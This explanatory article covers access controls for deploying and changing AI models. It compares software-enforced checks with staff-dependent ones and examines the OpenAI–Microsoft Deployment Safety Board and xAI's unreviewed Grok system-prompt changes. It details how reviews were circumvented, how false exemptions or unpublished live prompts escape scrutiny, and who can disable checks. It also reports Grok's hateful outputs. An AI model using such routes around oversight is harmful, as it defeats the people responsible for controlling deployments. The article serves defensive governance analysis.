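# Who can deploy or change an AI model: controls enforced by software and controls that depend on staff

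## What it means for software to enforce an access rule

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which file, program or machine. Organisations that build or run AI models apply it particularly to deploying a model, changing a deployed model, and reading its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which let anyone who copies them run it elsewhere). Organisations with similar written rules may enforce them very differently. In some, the computer blocks a forbidden action, while in others the action goes through and nothing happens until a colleague notices.

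### One rule in four forms

Take the rule "no new model version goes live without safety sign-off". An organisation can put it into practice in at least four ways.

- It writes the sentence into a policy document. An engineer who never read the document, or forgot it, can release the model and nothing stands in the way.
- It asks the engineer to fill in a form, get a safety reviewer's signature and file the result by hand. The form jogs the memory and leaves a trace, but the release command works just as well without it.
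- It runs a program that compares the live models with the signed-off models and sends an alert when they don't match. The alert arrives after the release.
- It sets up its servers so that they will not start a model version without a recorded sign-off. The engineer types the command and gets an error.

The policy document and the hand-filed form are process-dependent controls, which work only if people know the rule, remember it and choose to follow it. The refusing server is an infrastructure-enforced control. Software applies the rule at the moment of the action, so the forbidden action fails whatever the engineer knows or intends. The alert also relies on software to make the comparison, but it is a process-dependent control because the unapproved model is already answering users by then, and what happens next depends on somebody reading the alert and acting on it. It is still much better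 than a written policy alone.

Many real controls depend on both software and staff. A server that refuses requests without a sign-off still needs a person to record the sign-off, and if every engineer can write "approved" into that record, the server enforces very little. The mix varies between systems. Google checks its production software before a job starts, while a model registry (a catalogue of model versions) may hold an approval status that the release software never reads.

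### What there is to change

The word "model" in the rule is vaguer than it looks. The behaviour that users meet comes from several parts, and an engineer can change any of them and leave the rest alone:

- the weights themselves;
- fine-tuned versions, which engineers make by training existing weights further on new data;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's message;
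- serving settings, such as the limit on the length of an answer, the tools that the model may call, or the share of users who get a given version;
- safety classifiers, separate programs (often smaller models) that screen what goes into the model and what comes out.

A rule that covers only a model's weights may leave its system prompt and classifiers open to change. A server that blocks unreviewed weights can still run reviewed weights with a system prompt that somebody has just rewritten. This also undermines the safety reviewer's sign-off, because the reviewer tested one combination of weights, prompt and classifiers, and the results may not apply to another.

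Commercial products separate these checks in a similar way. Microsoft gives customers of its Azure cloud a ready-made rule that restricts which AI models their developers can deploy. The rule checks only a model's publisher and identifier against lists that the customer draws up. Turbot, which sells software for governing cloud accounts, lists separate controls for approved models, approved model versions and content filters in its release notes, *azure-prevention v5.2.0* (2026). A customer who turns on only the control for approved models has no assurance about the content filters.

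### How software decides a request

Suppose an engineer asks to put version 5 of a chat model into production. A system that enforces the sign-off rule goes through roughly these steps.

1. It establishes who is asking, from a password, a key or a certificate. Often the asker is a program, such as the deployment pipeline (the automated steps that carry a new version from development to live service).
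2. It looks up the role in which the asker is acting, for instance "release engineer".
3. It identifies the action: deploy, as opposed to read, edit or delete.
4. It identifies the object: version 5 of this model, in production. The name has to be exact. If a sign-off attaches to the label "version 5" and somebody can swap the file behind the label, the check will pass weights that nobody reviewed.
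5. It finds the policy that covers this combination, here "a release engineer may deploy a version that has a recorded safety sign-off", and looks for the record.
6. It allows or refuses the action. Where no policy grants permission, it should refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial of 1975 that set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, call this fail-safe defaults.
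7. It writes the request and the outcome to a log.

The argument for refusing by default is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator accidentally leaves a model off a list of permitted models, somebody tries to use it, gets an error and complains. When the list is of forbidden models instead, people can use the omitted model without getting an error, so nobody has a reason to check the list.

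One way to write down the policies is a grid. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, shows one with subjects (users and programs) as rows, objects (files, devices, other programs) as columns, and the permitted actions in the cells. An invented grid for a small AI company might look like this, with an empty cell meaning refusal:

| | Model weights | Production servers | System prompt | Sign-off record |
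| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | read | | | |
| Release engineer | | deploy | edit | read |
| Safety reviewer | | | read | write |
| Serving program | read | | read | read |

The rows here are mostly jobs, not named people. This is role-based access control: administrators grant permissions to roles and then make people members of roles, instead of granting permissions person by person. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave the idea a formal statement. Let s be a subject and t a transaction, meaning a procedure together with the data it works on. Write AR(s) for the role that s is currently using, RA(s) for the roles open to s, and TA(r) for the transactions that role r permits. They then require three things:

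1. s can execute t only if s has an active role, so AR(s) is not empty.
2. The active role must be one of those open to s: AR(s) ⊆ RA(s).
3. s can execute t only if the active role permits it: t ∈ TA(AR(s)).

Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that the third rule states a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Their example is a trainee who holds the role of supervisor but can perform only some of a supervisor's transactions. Similarly, only members of the release engineer role may deploy a model, and the safety sign-off is a further condition on whether they may deploy a particular version on a given day. An organisation that has clearly defined roles but lacks this condition has restricted the number of people who can release an unreviewed model, which is useful, but it has not enforced the sign-off rule.

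Ferraiolo and Kuhn use the example of a bank to explain why they tie permissions to transactions instead of using the simpler "read" and "write". A teller who enters a deposit and an accounting supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, and they differ only in the procedure that each may run. Something similar probably holds for model servers. Restoring last week's approved version and releasing a new one can both mean changing one line in one file, and an organisation may well want its night staff to be able to do only the former.

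Roles also prevent individuals from deciding who else gets access. Under the older discretionary scheme, a person with access to a file could pass that access on to others. Under a role-based scheme, a doctor can prescribe medicine but cannot give a nurse permission to prescribe it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn justify this by arguing that in many organisations the information belongs to the organisation, not to the employee who uses it. This is true of a company's model weights. The scheme stops a researcher from giving someone else permission to access the weights, but not from giving them a copy.

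Two further principles govern how to fill in the grid. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions that its task needs. A program that tests a model by sending it questions needs to reach the model's interface but not to read its weights. RAND, a US research organisation, applies the principle to customer-facing products in its *Baseline Security Controls* for AI systems, recommending that each application get its own access token and the minimum access to the model. Saltzer and Schroeder say the main benefit of least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

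Separation of duties means arranging permissions so that no one person can both make a change and approve it. In the grid above, the release engineer can read the sign-off record but not write to it. This is the static form, in which nobody who holds one role may hold the other. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this could be too rigid for commercial use and described a dynamic form, in which the same person may initiate and authorise payments, but may not authorise a payment they initiated. For a small AI company, where the people able to judge a model may be the people who built it, the dynamic form could be the only practical one. It requires software that compares individual identities as well as roles, so it would fail if a team shared an account.

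Neither form stops two people who cooperate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges this in its catalogue of security controls, where the stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion" (text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*). In the same text, NIST asks organisations not to let the staff who administer access control also administer audits. Otherwise, a person who can grant an improper permission may also be able to remove the evidence from the log.

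Software enforces an access rule as intended only if administrators keep group memberships up to date. When an employee changes jobs, an administrator has to remove the old membership and add the new one. If the administrator forgets, the software keeps giving the employee the access that came with the old job.

### When the enforcing component deserves trust

Anderson's panel wrote for a customer that wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that the attacker might be a legitimate user, so keeping outsiders off the machine would not stop the attack. It proposed what it called a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The panel required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people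 to analyse and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, nobody could know whether it met the first two conditions.

Anderson applied the conditions to a computer of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the conditions either, because it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several attempts to break in had succeeded.

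Anderson's point about exceptions matters most for AI deployment. He argued that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test. A company might have a sound check in its deployment pipeline but also an old script that copies a model straight to the servers during an outage. By Anderson's reasoning, the script is part of the control, and whoever can edit it can release any model.

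Saltzer and Schroeder called the second condition complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They included accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to forget, and they were skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Both warnings apply to servers that run AI models. A server that restarts after a crash and reloads its model from a local copy may never check the sign-off record. It may also rely on a sign-off it checked days earlier, which the reviewer has since withdrawn.

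It is doubtful that many real systems meet all three conditions. In 1972 Anderson thought that no commercially available system did. NIST's current catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes the reference monitor as control AC-25 in nearly his words, but CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a third-party guide to the catalogue, shows that none of the three security baselines (low, moderate and high) includes it. An organisation can therefore adopt even the high baseline without having to show that its enforcing component is always invoked, tamper-proof and testable. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to treat a violation of their own principles as a warning to look more closely, rather than treat the principles as absolute. That seems the sensible way to use Anderson's conditions on a modern cloud platform, which is surely too big to meet the third.

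Anderson noted that even a perfect reference monitor depends on the system identifying its users correctly, the machines being physically secure, and nobody interfering with the communication lines. Someone who steals a release engineer's password gets that engineer's permissions even when the monitor works as designed.

### Refusing an action and noticing it afterwards

Microsoft's rule for approved models can either prevent the deployment of an unlisted model or only detect it, depending on one setting. "Deny" blocks the deployment. "Audit" allows it and marks it as non-compliant on a dashboard, where it can take up to 24 hours to appear. "Disabled" turns the rule off. An organisation can truthfully report that it has a policy on approved models whichever of the three it uses.

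RAND recommends both restricting access to models and monitoring for misuse. Monitoring can catch what no rule anticipated, such as an authorised person behaving oddly, but its value depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If an alert fires within minutes of an unapproved model going live, an engineer can restore the old version, which limits the damage to what the model did in between. If somebody copies the weights to an outside machine, staff can learn of it from an alert but can't undo it.

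Saltzer and Schroeder called this trade-off compromise recording. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know. That can be enough if the owner can then make the stolen information worthless, as an army can by replacing a stolen battle plan. They thought the approach suited computers poorly, since a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the record of it. It also suits model weights poorly, because the theft need leave no visible damage and the stolen model works just as well after the owner discovers the theft.

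### What people still have to judge

A program can confirm that a sign-off exists for this version and that it came from a member of the safety team who did not also build the release, but it cannot confirm that the reviewer read the test results or that the tests were the right ones. Saltzer and Schroeder called this sort of rule a "prescript", meaning something a person must do before gaining access, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Software can make sure that the reviewer is asked to judge, but if the reviewer approves forty releases a week in two minutes each, the server will start all forty.

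A control that blocks unreviewed models can still let through an unsafe model that a reviewer has approved. The quality of the review therefore needs to be examined separately from the software. This gap is not a reason to go back to relying on a policy document, which depends on the same reviewer's judgment and also on everyone else remembering the rule.

### Four questions to ask of any control

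The quickest way to understand a control is to ask what it refuses, which component refuses it, how a request can go unchecked, and who can turn the control off. Microsoft's rule illustrates typical answers.

When set to "Deny", the software blocks the deployment of any model not covered by the customer's lists. It doesn't check whether anyone has reviewed a model's safety, so it enforces a safety sign-off only if the people who maintain the lists require one before adding an entry.

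Azure Policy, the part of Microsoft's cloud that evaluates customers' rules, blocks requests that break them. The engineer's own tools can display the restriction, but enforcement doesn't depend on them.

Microsoft's model router chooses among several models to answer each prompt. Microsoft says access rules for it are enforced through the web portal, the programming interface, the command line and deployment templates. That closes the most obvious gaps, but a request can still miss the check in other ways. A new rule takes at least 15 minutes to come into force. It covers only the subscription or resource group to which an administrator assigned it, so it does not apply to a developer using an account elsewhere. Microsoft also publishes a custom version of the rule that blocks creating or updating a deployment, but as worded, it does not cover a model that was already running.

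Creating and assigning these rules requires the role of Owner or Resource Policy Contributor. Someone with either role could presumably change "Deny" to "Audit", or add a blocked model to the list of allowed models, and then deploy that model. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of those who have access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. For the Azure rule, the next step is to check who can make somebody an Owner.

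## The OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

Azure's software blocks an unlisted model even if staff forget the rule. For the most powerful models in its own products, Microsoft has described a committee review that happens only if someone brings the model to the committee. OpenAI develops these models. Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, licenses them for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows, according to an agency report in Lokmat Times.

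In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The board's processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Bing. The review covered the model's capabilities and a written account by staff of how they had identified, measured and addressed its risks, including any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft ran its own review of the model inside the product, with the product's safeguards in place.

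Microsoft's description of the board omits the thresholds, the members, and whether either company could block a release the other wanted. It also doesn't mention software that checks for the board's decision before a model starts. The description is good evidence of what the rule was, but weaker evidence that people followed it, because Microsoft was describing its own process to a government.

Three episodes are relevant to whether people followed it. They also involve OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the Deployment Safety Board. The board of directors oversees the company and can dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

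### GPT-4 in Bing in India

Microsoft released Bing's chatbot as a limited preview in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that users in India had apparently used the chatbot months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated public testing to November 2022, with similar problems already evident. Which model those users were talking to is disputed.

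Microsoft allegedly tested GPT-4 before OpenAI had released it and without the safety board's clearance. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, says Microsoft did so against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, learned of the test informally after a directors' meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also says that OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless "leadership" means the directors.

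*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, matches The New Yorker's account on the main points. It says Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, and The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people, so the two reports may not be independent.

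Microsoft's statements have changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement does not rule out a later switch to GPT-4. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw then told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the India tests, but the company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after The New Yorker's article, but this report is second-hand and the timing could be wrong.

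Microsoft's confirmation establishes that it used GPT-4. The claims about the missing approval and about what the directors knew still rest on press reports.

The Wall Street Journal reported something similar about Bing's chatbot more generally. According to Warren's summary in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI's team warned Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead. If both reports are right, Microsoft treated OpenAI's objections as advice, whatever the joint process formally required.

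### Three enhancements and one approval

According to the same summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

This account also comes from press reporting. Toner's published remarks about Altman, made in public and under oath, are more general. In 2024 she said that the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in video testimony in May 2026 she described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified to similar doubts. These statements are consistent with the story about the enhancements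 but do not confirm it.

The story also includes no claim that OpenAI released the two enhancements that lacked approval. The failure was that the chief executive misinformed the directors about what the safety board had decided. They were relying on him for that information and found out it was wrong only because Toner learned otherwise.

### Murati's testimony

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described the remaining episode under oath. Her video deposition was shown to the jury on 6 May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, the 2024 lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026, The Verge), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined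 that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

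*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives Altman's claim and Murati's "no" but omits what Murati did next, so a reader could easily conclude that the model skipped its review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reports. When Molo put this to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, Schizer answered that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, so his answer is not evidence that the model escaped review. If Molo meant the model that Murati was describing, her testimony contradicts his claim that it was released without a review.

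Peters calls the model only "one of OpenAI's GPT models". The name GPT-4 Turbo comes from Molo and from reports of McCauley's deposition. According to one of those reports, which the site Sarkari Forms reposted, McCauley said that Altman claimed the exemption for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". That looks like a mix-up with the Bing test.

Murati is the only public source for this account, including Kwon's side of it, and she now runs a competitor of OpenAI. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), which makes a simple grudge less likely. Altman may also have misunderstood the lawyers.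 This hardly matters for judging the control, because either a mistaken or an invented exemption would have kept the model from review if Murati had accepted Altman's word.

### What Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft have answered

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Toner and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever against him. Altman said he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI dismissed Musk's allegations as sour grapes from a competitor. In 2024 it had not responded when Fortune asked for comment on Toner's account. None of these replies specifically addresses the legal department, the three enhancements or the India test.

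Microsoft's lawyers at the trial mostly tried to distance the company from the dispute. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that the lawyers repeatedly got witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati or the directors.

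### The four questions

On paper, the control blocks the release of a model that crosses a threshold until the safety board has reviewed it. The wording leaves room for argument, because someone at Microsoft could have said that a trial with some users in one country was neither a first release nor a downstream deployment. Microsoft's 2023 document lists "an incremental release strategy" among the steps that made Bing's chatbot safer, so a small early trial may have seemed cautious.

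The people running the launch enforce this control by holding the model back until the board has decided. Microsoft's description doesn't mention anything that would make a server reject the model if they launched it without a decision.

A request can go unchecked in at least three ways. A company can go ahead without clearance, as press accounts say Microsoft did in India. Murati's testimony suggests that someone senior can say the lawyers have ruled a review unnecessary, and the case of the enhancements suggests that someone senior can say the review has already happened. A chief executive needs no technical access to make either claim, only colleagues who take him at his word, as most people would.

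OpenAI and Microsoft defined the thresholds together, so presumably they could also change them. OpenAI's directors could overrule Altman, but they often knew little. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. When the directors fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and the directors reversed the decision within days. All but one of the directors who had voted to remove him later left the board. In September 2024 Altman left a newer safety committee at OpenAI, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). He can't vote on that committee's decisions, but as chief executive he can still tell staff that they don't need a decision from it.

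### What a software check would have stopped

Suppose OpenAI's production servers had refused to start any model version without a record of the safety board's decision on that exact version, and only the board could write that record.

In Murati's case, Altman's statement about the legal department would not have affected the launch, because the server would still have checked for the record. The model did go to the safety board, so the outcome would have been the same, but it would not have depended on Murati deciding to ask the general counsel. Without the server check, a junior engineer who heard that the lawyers had cleared a launch would probably have gone ahead.

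Some models fall below the thresholds and need no review, so the system must have a way to record an exemption. If any executive can enter one, a false exemption would still let a model skip review. If only the legal department can, the launch would have required Kwon's department to enter an exemption that, according to Murati, Kwon did not confirm.

The same servers would have blocked the two enhancements that lacked approval, if the check covered what they changed. A check on weights alone would miss a new tool or a rewritten system prompt of the kind that caused trouble at xAI, Musk's AI company. A check on servers would not have stopped Altman from telling the directors that the safety board had approved all three. The directors could have caught the error if they could have read the safety board's records. Giving them that access would cost almost nothing, and in this episode it would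 have helped more than blocking the enhancements.

The India test would have been harder to prevent, because Microsoft was running the model in its own product, where a check on OpenAI's servers would have no effect. Microsoft would have had to build the check into its own serving software, and so block its own launches. OpenAI could require this in the licence, but a licence is a process-dependent control between two companies, and Microsoft could breach it before OpenAI found out. A stronger option would be for OpenAI to keep the weights and have Bing send its users' questions to servers that OpenAI controls. OpenAI could then cut off a product that the safety board had not approved, though Microsoft might well have refused those terms.

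Even that would leave OpenAI dependent on Microsoft, since it develops its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure machines. Robertson and colleagues report that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying around the time of Altman's dismissal that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis is not a neutral witness, but the technical problem does not depend on her account. Anderson required a checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, which is difficult to achieve on machines owned by the company it is supposed to restrain.

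Better enforcement would not have improved the reviews themselves. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She also testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

A chief executive can order engineers to remove the check, or press for a higher threshold so that the next model falls below it. Software still makes it harder for an executive to bypass the review than it was at OpenAI. An executive who says that the lawyers have cleared a launch only has to convince one colleague, whereas removing the check requires an engineer to do it knowingly, and a second engineer if changes to the check need another person's approval. Either engineer could refuse or go to the directors, and the change would normally stay in the code's history.

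That history is useful only if someone outside the executive's control reads it and can act on it. This could be the directors, an outside auditor or, where the law requires reports on releases, a regulator. McCauley learned of the India test, but only informally. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted by Madhyamam, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", and a log entry could be ignored too.

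## The unreviewed changes to Grok's system prompt

The Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before their release. After release, a company can still change what a model tells its users, and the easiest way is to edit the system prompt. The edit takes effect as soon as the serving software starts using the new prompt, and it requires no change to the model's weights.

xAI runs the chatbot Grok on Musk's social network X. In 2025 it had three public failures that it traced to Grok's instructions.

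### February: an employee who did not ask

Within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the line was real. He said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

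In this explanation, the control depended on staff. VentureBeat reports that Babuschkin wished the employee had talked to him first, so the safeguard relied on a new colleague knowing to ask and choosing to do so. If software had blocked the edit until a second person approved it, the employee's understanding of xAI's culture wouldn't have mattered.

Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Another user replied that of course they couldn't, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Babuschkin had a motive to blame one employee, since the obvious alternative was that management had wanted the line. But his account also reflects badly on xAI's controls because, if it is true, one recent hire could change what Grok told all its users.

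Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt and they had caught the problem. But they caught it after it had begun to affect answers, and the wording was unusually blunt. A line that made Grok slightly more favourable to Musk might have lasted much longer.

### May: a review that somebody got round

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 AM Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed these claims. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions, which were about the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's earnings over the years, and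 a wrestling match.

xAI posted a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. The company called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It went on: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

So by May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone could still change the live prompt without going through it. This differs from Babuschkin's account of February, in which the employee hadn't asked first. xAI didn't say whether the review process already existed in February. Either way, it didn't meet Anderson's condition that a check must run on every access.

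xAI has not disclosed who made the change, by what route, or with what permissions. VentureBeat noted the lack of names and technical detail, and Engadget that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. "Circumvented" could describe an administrator using a right to skip approval, an engineer editing the live copy directly, or someone using a stolen account. Each would need a different repair, and outsiders have no good basis for choosing among them.

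Many headlines attributed the change to a "rogue employee", and WSVN wrote that xAI had not identified "the employee". xAI's statement mentions employees only once, when promising to limit what they could do in future. Grok generated one reply blaming "some rogue employee" and another doubting that Musk was the culprit. Neither reply is evidence of who made the change, because nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's records of it.

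### What the three remedies can do

xAI announced three remedies in the same statement. Only one of them could have stopped the change from going live.

xAI promised "additional checks and measures" so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". If "can't" is literal, this is an infrastructure-enforced control. The servers would have to load prompts only from a source where every change needs approval. Google has a similar requirement for the configuration of its production software. Engineers also could not have routine permission to edit the live copy. But "checks and measures" could equally mean a stricter rule and a warning to staff.

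xAI also did not say who could switch the checks off. In July 2025, after the Pentagon announced a contract for a government version of Grok, a group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it, according to Jewish Insider. A check that applies to every engineer but not to the owner would have prevented the February edit as Babuschkin described it, but would not stop a change the owner ordered.

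The second remedy was a team on duty 24 hours a day to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. The team detects problems only after users have seen them, but xAI can then restore an old prompt quickly. The team can also catch harmful changes that reviewers approved. Replies about South Africa under a question about baseball stand out, but someone reading one answer at a time could easily miss that the February instruction had made Grok leave out sources.

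xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files along with a history of every change. The first versions included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, Newsday reported. xAI invited the public to comment on every change, but it didn't say that a change would wait for comments before going live. Publication therefore only informs. It may help outsiders detect a bad instruction, provided that the instruction appears in the published file.

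### The published prompt and the running prompt

The file on GitHub and the prompt that Grok receives are separate copies. Unless xAI has linked them, someone could repeat the May change by editing only the live copy, and people who checked the public file would not see the change.

To show that the published prompt matches the one Grok receives, xAI would have to capture the text at the last step before it reaches the model, because the serving software may assemble a prompt from several files and add instructions along the way. It could then compute a digest of that text, a short code that changes if any character changes, and compare it with the digest of the published version. Variable parts such as the date would need separate treatment. Only xAI, or an auditor it lets in, can do this, because outsiders can't see what its servers send to the model.

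Outsiders can ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, which at least tests the running system. In February, it mattered that xAI did not keep the prompt hidden. But the chatbot's answer can mislead. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison describes a user's report that the most expensive version of Grok refused to show its prompt. A later screenshot seemed to show the same version printing it. Willison first thought the refusal might have been a display bug, then added that Grok might have found the ordinary version's prompt by searching the web. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell for sure.

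### July: an update that xAI called unintended

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after xAI announced the remedies, Grok's account on X posted praise of Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave advice on breaking into a user's house. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had gone live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and had reactivated a set of deprecated instructions.

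xAI said it identified the harmful lines by "ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and seeing how the replies change. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

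Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave a similar account in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

That may be right about what changed, but it doesn't fully explain why the change did so much damage. Willison relays Ian Bicking's objection that a tweak to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training left it unusually easy to push, and a reviewer who judged a prompt by its wording would underestimate the risk.

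Another possible cause of the posts is a line in the published prompt. The line, added in an update that JNS dates to 6 July, told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Willison's first guess was that it had contributed to the behaviour, but xAI later blamed different lines. Without the results of xAI's experiments, outsiders can't tell how much the published line contributed.

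Willison pointed out that the lines xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. That fits xAI's account of forgotten instructions in old code, but it also means that someone could have read every published version without seeing the text that, according to xAI, caused the trouble. Willison noted that xAI was updating the files by hand and suggested publishing them automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would keep the public files current but would still miss instructions that other code adds later, as seems to have happened here.

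Neither xAI's public explanation nor the passages quoted from Lim's letter show whether anyone reviewed the July update. xAI called it "unintended", whereas it had called the May change "unauthorized". If an engineer did approve the update, they approved a change to code and may never have seen the old instructions that the code would switch on. If nobody did, the checks promised in May either weren't in place or didn't cover that code. In either case, a rule that blocks unreviewed edits to a prompt file could have failed to stop the update, because the file might not have changed.

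Reading the instructions might not have helped either, because most reviewers would pass a line like "Keep it engaging". Its effect on Grok became clear only in the replies, so a reviewer would have needed to test the assembled prompt on hostile threads before release. Lim said that xAI already carried out "extensive evaluations" before any update and had now added more pre-release tests. She is not quoted as saying whether the earlier evaluations missed the problem or this update bypassed them.

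Monitoring was also slow. xAI says the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which would have been at about 3 PM on 8 July. xAI also says it noticed the replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before it disabled the bot. It is not publicly known whether the promised round-the-clock team was working by then.

### What xAI has published since

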